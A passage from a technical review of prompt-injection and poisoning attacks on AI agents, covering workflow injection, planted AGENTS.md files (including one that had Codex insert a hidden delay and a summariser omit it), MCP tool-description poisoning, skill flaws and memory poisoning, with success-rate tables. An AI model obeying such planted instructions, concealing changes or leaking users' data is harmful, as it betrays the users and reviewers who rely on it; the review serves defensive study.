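A more resistant model would reduce a, and Isbarov and colleagues report that leading models increasingly resist instructions in issues and proposed changes. But when they tested agents from four providers in real, temporary repositories, every agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The worst attacks depended on how the workflow stored credentials or loaded instruction files. Benchmarks that only simulate an agent's tools can miss such problems. Of 14 attacks that worked in the real repositories, AgentDojo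 wrongly predicted that 10 would fail, while InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. In one case, the simulated shell lacked the credential that a real workflow contains.

Cline's flaw was not unusual. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, traced how strangers' text moved through 13,392 agent workflows. They confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, 343 of them previously unknown. Some could be exploited without the agent misusing a tool, because a later script used the agent's output without checking it. "Exploitable" means that an attacker's text could reach something sensitive, not that anyone had attacked the project or that every model would follow the injected instructions.

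Wang and colleagues also examined 1,033 ready-made components for adding AI to workflows and found that only 21 explicitly controlled who could start them. Like Khan, they had trouble getting maintainers to respond. They prioritized 187 of the new flaws for reporting and had received 26 replies when they wrote the paper.

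## Instruction files and tool descriptions written by an attacker

Developers often give coding agents standing instructions in a file, often named AGENTS.md, that explains how to build the project, which conventions to follow and how to run the tests. Agents also rely on descriptions of their tools to choose which one to use. Agents tend to trust both kinds of text more than a web page or an email, so an attacker who can write either kind has a good chance of steering them.

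### How a software library gave Codex instructions

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test attack on OpenAI's Codex by the company's red team, employees who look for weaknesses by attacking systems. They prepared a small program that prints "Hello, World!" and a malicious library for it to use. They then asked Codex to change the greeting, a task it performed in an isolated environment without internet access. The attack had five steps:

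1. Codex built the program, which ran the library's code.
2. The library looked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment but not on an ordinary developer's machine.
3. Because the setting was there, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project.
4. Codex found the file and followed it. It inserted a five-minute pause at the start of the program, with a comment asking other AI systems not to mention the pause.
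5. The model that summarises proposed changes obeyed the comment and left the pause out of its summary.

The planted file also contained an instruction to ignore the user's request but use that request as the description of the change. A reviewer who relied on the description would have expected a new greeting, but the finished code that NVIDIA shows still prints the old one and adds a five-minute delay.

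Libraries normally affect a program through their code, but this one wrote text to an AGENTS.md file, which Codex accepted as instructions because of the file's name. Both steps worked as designed, since build tools let libraries write files and developers want Codex to follow AGENTS.md. NVIDIA does not report how many times the team tried the attack or how often it worked.

### What an attacker who can already run code gains

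NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack could do beyond an ordinary compromised library, and whether a reviewer would see the change in the code. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker must already be able to run code in the build.

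For the harm in the demonstration, the objection is even stronger than NVIDIA concedes. The program uses the malicious library every time it prints its greeting, so the attacker could have put the pause in the library without using an agent or an instruction file.

An agent can still give the attacker more than the library alone can. A pause that Codex writes becomes part of the project's own code, with a misleading description, so it remains after the developer replaces the library. An agent can also read the program and fit the change to it, whereas the library's author cannot know in advance what each program looks like. NVIDIA made a similar point to OpenAI and added that manual review of code changes has limits.

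NVIDIA also suggests that attackers could use a proposed change to run code in the automated checks that many projects apply before accepting it. The attack would then spread beyond Codex's isolated environment. But those checks would often run the malicious library anyway, so attackers would probably gain little unless the library is present only in the agent's environment.

OpenAI's conclusion is therefore reasonable for this demonstration, but it does not cover every attack through instruction files because it assumes the attacker can run code. Some attackers can only place a text file where an agent will read it.

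NVIDIA recommends fixing the exact version of each library, controlling who can change AGENTS.md and setting alerts for unexpected edits. It also recommends using security agents to audit proposed changes, but an auditing agent would read the same comment that misled the summariser and could be misled too.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, published a case of this kind on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that nobody knew how the file had got there.

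The researchers think a website put the AGENTS.md file in Downloads, since a page can make a browser save a file there without a click. An operating system asks for approval before it runs a downloaded program, but a text file does not trigger that check. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there with Codex. The attack therefore works only if the user visits the malicious page and later starts Codex in Downloads.

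Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers start an agent in Downloads at least occasionally, and that Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. Without the total number of sessions, these figures do not show what share of sessions start there.

Forever tested the customer's file on Codex and wrote a different file for Claude Code.

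| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the file | The attacker | Forever's researchers |
| What the agent does | Changes its settings and installs a package | Sends its requests to the model through the attacker's server |
| Share of attempts that worked | Over 90% | About 50% |
| Further effect | Later Codex sessions in any folder also run the attacker's command | The attacker obtains the user's login token and can answer in the model's place |

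Most of the Codex tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to deceive, but the rates can't be compared directly because the two files had different aims. Style also mattered. Codex refused a short request to install the package, whereas the attacker's file hid the request in a long, dull document that looked like engineering guidelines.

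In the Claude Code attack, a text file is enough to let the attacker read the agent's traffic and send it false tool calls, as a malicious router can.

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes other suspicious files of this sort, which people submitted to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service. Two unrelated settings files redirected Claude Code to outside servers. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra consider such redirection indistinguishable from ordinary malware, but the files also contained access keys, so they could have come from resellers who give customers a ready-made configuration. A clearer case is a skill file that contained instructions to send out the user's keys under the pretext of maintenance and not to mention it. The file had gone undetected for nearly two months. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report a consistent increase in skill files with risky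 or malicious instructions during 2026, but they give no counts, and their article promotes Google's detection product.

According to TechRadar, Forever says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That is true of the present design, but the developers could change it, for example by having the agent treat the Downloads folder as untrusted or show the user any new instruction file before following it. Forever advises keeping agents out of that folder, reading unfamiliar instruction files first, and leaving approval prompts and sandboxes on.

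### A repository that fetches its harmful part later

Inspecting the files in advance may not be enough. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, demonstrates an attack using a public repository that contains no malicious command. A developer asks Claude Code to get the project running, and the agent installs the listed components. When it tries to use the software, it gets an error message with an instruction to run a setup step first, and it runs that step. The setup script looks up a text record on the internet, supposedly a configuration value, and executes whatever the record contains.

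In the demonstration, the record contained a command that gave the attacker remote control of the computer with the developer's permissions. The developer saw only two routine initialisation messages. The attacker could change the command at any time by editing the record, without modifying the repository.

Claude Code never had the harmful command in its context. Once it decided to fix an error in the documented way, it had no further chance to refuse, as with the library in the travel-agent example. Training a model to recognise malicious instructions would do little here because the instructions Claude Code read were ordinary.

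Hall and Engelbrecht go too far, though, when they write that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. The repository contains a script that executes text from a source its author controls, and a careful reviewer would object to that whatever the text is. A person who followed the setup instructions by hand would also fall victim. Using an agent makes the attack easier mainly because it removes a chance for someone to read the script before it runs. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many trials they ran, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

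They recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. This is reliable only if the agent then executes exactly the text it showed, because a fetched record could change between the approval and the run.

### Three phases of using a tool

These cases involve outside code as well as outside text. *SOK*, another version of Jiang and colleagues' survey, divides an agent's use of outside code into three phases. In discovery, the agent settles on a particular tool. In implementation, the program loads the tool's code. In invocation, the tool runs with certain arguments and a certain amount of authority. *SOK* writes this last phase as

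Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

where T is the tool, θ its arguments, C the credentials and resources within its reach, o its output and Δ its effects on the outside world.

Safe use depends on four properties. Suppose the travel agent needs a tool to convert hotel prices into euros:

- **Identity:** the name leads to the intended converter and not to a namesake from another publisher.
- **Matching meaning:** the tool that the agent picks for this purpose really does convert currencies.
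- **Bounded authority:** the converter can look up exchange rates but cannot read the traveller's passport file.
- **Intact code:** the code that loads does what its publisher advertised and nothing else.

If any one of them fails, the tool can do harm. The table shows where attackers can break each property.

| Phase | Attack | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Register a tool name that models tend to invent | Identity |
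| | Write a description that fits common requests better than the genuine tool's | Matching meaning |
| Implementation | Hide code that stays inactive until a trigger appears | Intact code |
| | Add a malicious component that the tool's setup installs | Intact code |
| Invocation | Get the agent to use a broad permission for something the user did not request | Bounded authority |
| | Alter an argument, such as the recipient of a message | Matching meaning, applied to the arguments |

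The 0DIN attack belongs to the implementation phase, as does the unauthorised Cline release, which delivered altered code under a genuine package name. NVIDIA's attack also begins in that phase, but the harm comes from the text that the library writes. The phases are a good checklist of places to put controls, but they are less useful for sorting whole attacks, which often begin in one phase and do their damage in another.

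### Package names that nobody has registered

Language models sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist. An attacker who guesses one of the invented names can register a malicious package under it, so an installation that would have failed installs the attacker's package instead. *SOK* calls this "hallucination squatting". It cites a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who found that the invented names are predictable and recur across models and prompts. This regularity makes the attack practical, because an attacker would gain nothing by registering a name that appeared only once.

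TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports related evidence from working systems. Researchers examined 6,214 live domains, including those of defence contractors and Fortune 500 companies, for llms.txt files, which site owners write to help AI agents read their sites. On 120 domains, about 2%, these files referred to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when installed. Within an hour, they received signals from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. They said that Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, had installed such packages.

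This finding covers more than names invented by a language model. A package may also be missing because its owner renamed it or an employee mistyped its name, and TechRadar does not say how many of the names a model invented. Still, the finding is evidence that agents inside real companies read a page and ran a stranger's code because of it, which scans of the public web could not provide. Nobody had to plant an instruction, because the companies' own documentation already contained one.

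*SOK* suggests lists of approved packages as a defence. Such a list would have stopped these installations, but it would not stop an agent from misusing an approved package.

### Tool descriptions and MCPTox

An attacker can also influence an agent through a tool that the agent never uses. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The program that runs the agent connects to one or more MCP servers, and each server returns the names and plain-language descriptions of its tools. The program adds all of these names and descriptions to the context before the user asks for anything.

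In the mailbox example, the developer wrote all of part A, including the three tool descriptions. With MCP, outsiders may write some of it. An attacker can hide instructions there, which are then present at every later step. Researchers call this tool poisoning.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested it with the descriptions of 353 real tools from 45 real servers. In each of 1,348 test cases, they added one poisoned description to the genuine ones and gave the agent an innocent request. (Their breakdown of the cases by type adds up to 1,497, a discrepancy they do not explain.) They used three kinds of attack:

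- A tool with a common function, such as telling the time, has a description that requires the agent to read a private key file first.
- A supposed background check has a description that requires the same step before any file operation.
- A description contains a rule that changes the details of another tool's calls, for example by replacing the recipient of every email.

*MCPTox* counts an attack as successful only if the agent uses a genuine tool for the harmful action. It counts a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, because users and permission systems are more likely to detect an unfamiliar tool. It records the calls a model requests but not their external effects, so its definition of success is looser than the one in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*.

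The average attack success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. It was 72.8% for o1-mini, 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning. Changing a detail of a tool call worked best, at 46.7% on average, probably because the agent still performs the action the user wanted and only one value is wrong. Models refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the description rather than recognising an attack.

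Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for reasoning support this. Attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded in 23.7% of cases with reasoning off and 58.5% with it on, and the other three sizes of Qwen3 showed the same pattern. The evidence on model size is weaker. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded in 41.8% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter version, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

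Attack texts from InjecAgent succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases when Wang and colleagues moved them from tool results into tool descriptions. A tool result is the latest text in the context, so a bare command there stands out. A poisoned description sits among many others, possibly long before the agent acts, and needs to specify when the action applies and give a believable reason for it. A test that covers only tool results can therefore be very misleading about an agent's resistance to poisoned descriptions, and the reverse is probably also true.

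### Log-To-Leak: a task completed and copied to the attacker

Poisoned descriptions can also cause harm without changing anything the user asked for. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who runs one of the MCP servers a user has enabled. The attacker offers a logging tool, and a description on the same server presents logging as a required last step. The agent does its work with other companies' tools, then sends the attacker a record of the user's request, the name of the server it used, that server's response and the agent's answer.

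The experiments covered four models and five servers, with 555 user requests in all. GPT-5 could not produce valid tool calls for two of the servers, which left 18 combinations of model and server. Accuracy in the table is the average share of the four items that the agent copied correctly when it made the logging call.

| Model | Servers | Attack success rate | Accuracy of the record | Change in user tasks completed (percentage points) |
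|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 62.6–86.0% | 81.6–94.8% | −0.3 to +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 96.2–100% | 76.6–86.0% | −1.8 to +6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 100% | 93.5–95.6% | −21.5 to −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 84.9–95.2% | 80.2–94.1% | −1.7 to +1.4 |

All the models except GPT-5 completed about as many tasks under attack as without it, so a user who judged the agent by its results would see nothing wrong.

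The 100% rate for GPT-5 is far above its low rate in the Arena. How the Arena counts attempts explains some of the gap, but the type of action probably matters more. Many companies require logs, so a logging step in a tool description gives little sign of theft. Results from different wordings support this explanation. With GPT-4o and the GitHub server, descriptions that only named the logging tool and told the agent to use it succeeded 12.4% of the time at best. The most successful version, which also specified when to log, gave a reason and called the step mandatory, reached 66.8%.

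The defences that Hu and colleagues tested on this model and server hardly helped. The attack succeeded in 62.6% of cases without any defence and in 55.4% to 60.5% with each of three defences, one of which used a language model to check the descriptions. One detector marked all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe. Another caught 91 but also flagged 85.5% of harmless descriptions.

Permissions are a more promising place to intervene. The attack works only if the surrounding program lets the agent call the logging tool without separate approval, and Hu and colleagues recommend that the program itself decide whether to allow such additional calls. If the program left that decision to the user, the user would still have to recognise that the call is unnecessary. The attack also worked in two commercial products, Cursor and Claude Desktop, but these were single demonstrations that don't measure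 a success rate.

### Agent skills and accidental flaws

A skill combines an instruction file with scripts and outside components, so all three phases apply to it. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public registry, as of March 2026. They looked for mistakes by well-meaning authors, not for malicious skills. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email may be able to exploit these mistakes through the agent.

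Li and colleagues identified the components of 3,128 skills and found that 49.6% of these skills depended on an outdated component with a publicly known vulnerability. Text from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Flaws in the skills' own scripts were rarer but more serious. Manual review confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by the agent could end up running as a command. The researchers tested 22 of these script flaws in a sandbox and could exploit 21, but they could exploit none of the 14 outdated components they tested.

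Setup instructions like those in the 0DIN attack were also more common in documentation than in installation scripts. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills have risky installation commands in the instruction file, which the model reads every time it uses the skill, while about 40 have them in an installer. A security scan limited to installers would miss nearly all of these commands.

They then used an agent running on GPT-4o mini to test 200 skills that their automatic scan had flagged. They planted text in outside content and checked whether it ran as a command on the agent's machine. It did for 97 of the skills (48.5%). In 95 of these cases, the attack took effect in the shell rather than in the skill's code. The agent had copied the planted text, such as a supposed city name, into a command line. Shells treat certain character sequences as another command to run first, so the attacker's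 command ran before the skill started.

To confirm this, Li and colleagues repeated the 97 successful attacks with two different tools. The attack worked again for 92 skills when the agent used a shell, but for only 10, or 5.0% of the original 200, when the agent used a tool that starts a program directly and passes the arguments as plain text. The second tool protects command lines in the same way that parameterised queries protect databases. It closes one route by which planted text becomes code, and skill developers don't have to change anything, but a model can still follow planted instructions.

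The 48.5% is a share of skills that had already looked suspicious, and GPT-4o mini is a small, old model. In a few further tests, the larger GPT-4o refused values that were recognisably code. Li and colleagues expect stronger models to block more of the obvious payloads but still pass on values that look like ordinary arguments.

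## False memories that act in later sessions

An agent with persistent memory saves records in one session and reads them in later ones. An attacker who gets a false record into that memory, which researchers call memory poisoning, can influence later sessions even if the agent never opens the attacker's page or file in them. Memory poisoning often succeeded in tests published in 2026, but the highest reported success rates are for single stages of the attack, and the whole attack succeeds less often.

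### How agents keep memory

| Form | What the agent keeps | How it returns to the context | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Short statements, such as the user's preferences | The program adds all of them or a selection | ChatGPT |
| Past episodes | Notes on earlier sessions | A search picks the notes most similar to the new request | A-MEM |
| Files | Rules and project knowledge in plain text | The program loads some files at the start, and the agent opens others | Claude Code |
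| Compressed histories | Summaries of earlier conversations | The summary stands in for the original text | Claude |

Many products combine these forms, and products also differ in which component writes the records. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) distinguishes two arrangements. In one, used by ChatGPT, the model calls a memory tool. In the other, used by the open-source memory system Mem0, a separate memory manager reads the exchange afterwards and uses its own language model to select what to keep.

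A similarity search converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then returns the stored records whose lists are closest to that of the user's request.

### The three stages of an attack

In the mailbox example, suppose the building manager's altered message contains a claim that the user wants copies of signed contracts sent to an archive, at an address the attacker owns. The assistant summarises the urgent mail and saves the claim as one of the user's preferences. The session ends, and the program clears the context. A month later, the user asks the assistant to send a signed lease to a landlord. The program adds the saved preference to the context. Nothing in this second session shows that a stranger wrote the preference, and the assistant sends the attacker a copy of the lease.

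The attack has to pass three stages: the agent must write the record, a later session must retrieve it, and the model must act on it. The probability of success in one later session is

P = P(write) × P(retrieve) × P(act)

where each factor applies only to the cases that passed the stage before. If a stored record fails in one session, it gets another chance in the next, which is its main advantage over an ordinary injection.

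### What access earlier attacks needed

The early attacks differ mostly in how the false text gets into the store. PoisonedRAG targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and gives the model the best matches. The attacker needs to get a few specially written documents into the collection. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemPoison* that AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on agents' memory, requires write access to the memory database. An attacker with that access has already broken into the system, so AgentPoison is weak evidence of what a Man-in-the-Environment (MitE) adversary can do. MINJA works through ordinary queries, but the attacker must write a separate text for each question they want to affect.

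Wang and colleagues also object that these attacks treat memory as a passive store. Many current systems extract what seems important and rewrite it, which can discard the attacker's text or split it into unrelated records. MemPoison is designed to survive this. The attacker writes one coherent statement that links the false claim to a trigger, a phrase that will later cause the search to retrieve the poisoned record, so that the system stores the two together. An optimisation program makes the trigger resemble a proper name, because models that rewrite text tend to leave names unchanged. The program also chooses a trigger that gives all texts containing it similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary text, so the record is retrieved when the trigger appears and seldom otherwise.

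The attack's best success rate was 95%. The attacker does not need access to the database, but does need their own embedding model for the optimisation and a way to get the text into it. One way is to join a workplace chat whose members share one assistant and its memory, though this falls outside the MitE model because the attacker is a user. The other is to plant the text in a page or document that the victim's agent reads. The trigger must also appear in the later session, for instance in a second document.

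### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues study an attack that needs no trigger. As in the MitE model, the attacker controls only a document or web page, cannot read the stored memories and takes no part in the later conversation.

The researchers wanted one reusable text into which an attacker could insert any false memory. One language model proposed versions, the researchers tested each on a batch of documents, and a second model examined the failures and suggested causes. The first model then revised its proposals. The attacker can also make the false memory more likely to be retrieved by rewording it so that its embedding is closer to those of questions the user is likely to ask.

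The write test covered 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal characteristics. In the other 200, it was meant to cause a harmful action, such as sending out files. A write counted only if the stored record kept the attacker's meaning.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs, written by the model's own tool | Harmful actions, written by the model's own tool | Harmful actions, written by a separate manager |
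|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The manager in these tests saw only the user's question and the model's answer, not the poisoned document, so the attack had to get the false claim into the answer and the manager then had to select it for storage. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested five small models as managers on the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24.3% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager in the main experiment, stored it in 63.8%.

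The surrounding program also affects the results. GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tool of Claude or Gemini. They had reconstructed each company's setup largely from leaked system prompts, so the real products may behave somewhat differently. In a small check on the real web interfaces, the attack worked in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude. But the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the check confirms that the attack works on real products but doesn't measure how often.

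To test the later stages, the researchers put false memories among ordinary ones and started a new session in which half the tasks were related to the false memory. With harmful-action memories, a language model that selected relevant records retrieved the false one for 94 to 98% of related tasks and 13 to 18% of unrelated ones. Once the false memory was in the context, the agents acted on it in 60 to 89% of related tasks and 6 to 17% of unrelated ones. The difference is probably because a false preference that fits the task looks like information that memory is supposed to supply.

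### From the headline figures to the whole attack

The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* reports a 99.8% rate for writing false memories and a 60 to 89% rate for harmful actions after retrieval. (The introduction wrongly describes the second as a retrieval rate.) The two rates shouldn't be multiplied because the first comes from memories about preferences and beliefs, which are easier to plant than harmful-action memories. For the second test, the researchers also placed the memories themselves, using a version written by a more compliant model if the tested model refused a direct request to save one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 43.5% of the harmful-action memories, so its 60% harmful-action rate partly reflects memories it would probably never have written.

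An appendix follows the same attacks through all three stages. The table shows what happened to 100 harmful-action memories per model when the later task was related, and the final result for another 100 when the task was unrelated. DeepSeek V4 Pro is not included.

| Model | Written | Written and retrieved | Acted on, related task | Acted on, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 73 | 63 | 3 |
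| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 78 | 65 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 63 | 60 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83 | 81 | 66 | 3 |

For GPT-5.4, the calculation is

0.810 × 0.901 × 0.863 = 0.63

The 99.8% figure for GPT-5.5 shrinks in the same way. In the test described in the appendix, the model saved all 100 false preferences and beliefs to memory, a later session retrieved 95 of them, and 58 affected its answers.

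These rates are still high, but they depend on the user giving the agent the poisoned document and later asking for something related. The rates for unrelated tasks are low only when the retrieval system is selective. A similarity search that always returns a fixed number of records retrieved the harmful-action memories in nearly every unrelated session, even when it returned only five of 40 to 60 records. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that with such a search, up to 27.5% of attacks would succeed on an unrelated task.

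### Writing a fact and overwriting a trusted file

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that untrusted content rarely makes an agent overwrite its own trusted files. This study and the one behind the write rates above tested different write paths, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Pulipaka and colleagues used wording refined by an automated search to attack memory tools designed to save facts from conversations. Gadgil and colleagues studied files in Claude Code and Codex that contain standing rules and project knowledge. They put the payloads in these files themselves and left how an attacker would do so outside the study's scope. Their claim that overwriting is rare rests on a few exploratory attempts, for which they give no success rate.

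An agent will plausibly note a preference more readily than it will edit its rules, but the size of the difference is unknown. A more thorough search might find wording that works on files too. Attackers also have other routes. Gadgil and colleagues cite a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious package changed Claude Code's memory files directly, a route Anthropic has since closed. Users copy rule files from public repositories, along with any malicious instructions in them.

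The experiments used the workspace of an invented software engineer. One planted rule required new programs to print the user's private key, one required the use of an old library with known security flaws, and one required the agent to recommend a particular credit card. Each rule was in a different file, so their results are not directly comparable. The first figure in each table cell is how often the agent carried out the rule in a single session, and the second is how often the rule was still in the files after three successive sessions. Each figure is based on ten trials.

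| Model | Print the key | Install the old library | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 20% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

With ten trials, the exact percentages mean little. For example, Haiku printed the key in 80% of single sessions but in 60% of first sessions in a sequence, although the task was the same.

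The persistence figures are more informative because they show that a model can refuse an instruction without removing it. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but it left the rule in place in every sequence. It also recognised the credit-card rule as an injection, warned the user and asked whether to delete it, which seems sensible for an agent that should not edit the user's files on its own. But the rule remains for any weaker model that later works in the same folder. GPT-5.2 did worse in one case, although it did not carry out the attack. It mistook the library rule for a legitimate requirement and moved it to AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

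### MemoryDojo: one poisoned result and many later tasks

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, follow a planted text through a long sequence of sessions. If τ_t is everything that happens in session t, x_t is the user's request and M_t is the memory after the session, then

M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t)

U is the memory system's update operation, which may include extracting, merging or linking records. ρ is its retrieval method, and c_t is the material the system adds to the context before the agent starts work. The attacker adds text to one tool result in one session and does nothing afterwards. Since each session starts with a fresh context, the text can affect later sessions only through M.

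The benchmark has 155 sequences built from AgentDojo's simulated email, travel, banking and chat tasks. The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one of these areas, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a simple payload and the second is for a payload that another model refined for that memory system.

| Memory system | Main form of memory | Payload written (simple) | Later tasks that retrieved it (simple) | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such task |
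|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% / 44.0% | 45.7% / 71.0% |
| Graphiti | Graph of people, things and their relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% / 9.3% | 24.7% / 30.1% |
| Letta | Layers, some always in the context | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% / 46.3% | 16.7% / 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% / 21.0% | 14.5% / 39.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% / 29.8% | 38.7% / 66.7% |

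Mem0's extraction step discarded the simple payload in about two-fifths of cases, which partly supports Wang and colleagues' objection to earlier attacks. However, Mem0 stored the refined payload in 77.4% of cases. Graphiti stored nearly everything but usually returned short statements of how things are related, which often omitted the payload. A company that checked only what Graphiti had stored would therefore overestimate the danger.

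With all five memory systems, the refined payloads led the agent to carry out the attacker's goal more often in later tasks than in the session where it first read the text. The rate in that first session was 4.3 to 25.8%, depending on the system. A safety test that ends with the first session can therefore miss most of the effect.

Memory that already held harmless conversations gave some protection. After about 50 earlier conversations, and with tasks from all four areas mixed together, the agent acted on the payload in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But small rates add up over a long sequence. With Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, 45.2% of sequences still included at least one harmful task.

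### Storing an instruction without acting on it

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an attack that spans four sessions. In the first, the user asks the agent to find compliance rules in a document collection and save them. One of the documents contains a false rule that every outgoing email must be copied to an address the attacker owns. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review the stored policies and draft a project update. Because the user asks the agent to save rules, getting the false rule into memory is much easier here than in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues.

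Seven models sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven others did so at least once. GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's address in all 40 of its runs but sent no email to anyone. The user had asked only for a draft, so this result does not show that GPT-5.4 would refuse to follow the malicious rule. When Leong supplied the content of the update and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also sent nothing to the attacker before, did so in 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

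Storing an instruction and acting on it are therefore separate events. If a stored instruction has had no effect so far, that is poor evidence that the model will resist it, because the model may not yet have received a request that triggers it.

Some models called the memory tool without storing the rule. GPT-5.6 Terra called it in eight of ten runs, but the saved text never included the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 saved the address only in security warnings. A researcher who counted calls to the memory tool would have recorded all of these as successful writes.

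Two mistakes in Leong's earlier work show how easily a faulty test can make agents look safe. In an initial screening of 21 models, none sent anything to the attacker in 210 runs, because the document collection was empty. Later, a programming error meant that only the name of each record was saved, not its content. GPT-5.1 sent data to the attacker in none of ten runs with that error and in all ten runs without it.

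### Why recovery is difficult

Clearing the context does not remove a false memory, because the next session reads the stored record again. Someone has to find the record and delete it, which is hard to do by inspection because it may look like an ordinary preference. A memory manager that receives only the model's answer cannot label the claim as coming from a stranger's document.

Deleting the original record may also leave copies behind. When an agent acts on a false preference, the memory system stores a description of the session in which it did so. Yang and colleagues found that, with the refined payloads, 37 to 63% of the retrievals in later sessions that contained poisoned material included some written after the original. In 0.6 to 17.5%, all the poisoned material was written later, so deleting the original would not have changed what the agent read. Several records that agree can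 also make a false rule look like an established practice.

An attack can also persist outside memory, in the code the agent writes. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Haiku followed the rule about the private key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. They attribute the increase to the program Haiku wrote in the first session, which already contained the key-printing code and made the rule look like normal project style. Removing the rule from memory would leave that program in place.

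Finally, the agent may still have access to the source of the false memory. In Leong's tests of open models, the agent searched the document collection again during an unrelated session in 1,480 of 2,520 attacked runs. An agent whose memory had just been cleaned could relearn the same rule this way.

A thorough recovery would therefore start by blocking the source document and stopping new writes to memory. The company could then restore a copy of the memory from before the first exposure, but would lose every legitimate record added since. To keep those, it would need to know which later records derive from the poisoned one, and most memory systems do not record this. It would also have to check files and other outputs that the agent had produced since the exposure.

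### Checks before a record is written

A system could refuse to save anything from outside content unless the user confirms it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways of telling the model to follow such a rule. The table shows how often the attack still planted a false preference or belief through the model's memory tool. The first figure is for the original attack, and the second is for a version that the attack program adapted to the defence.

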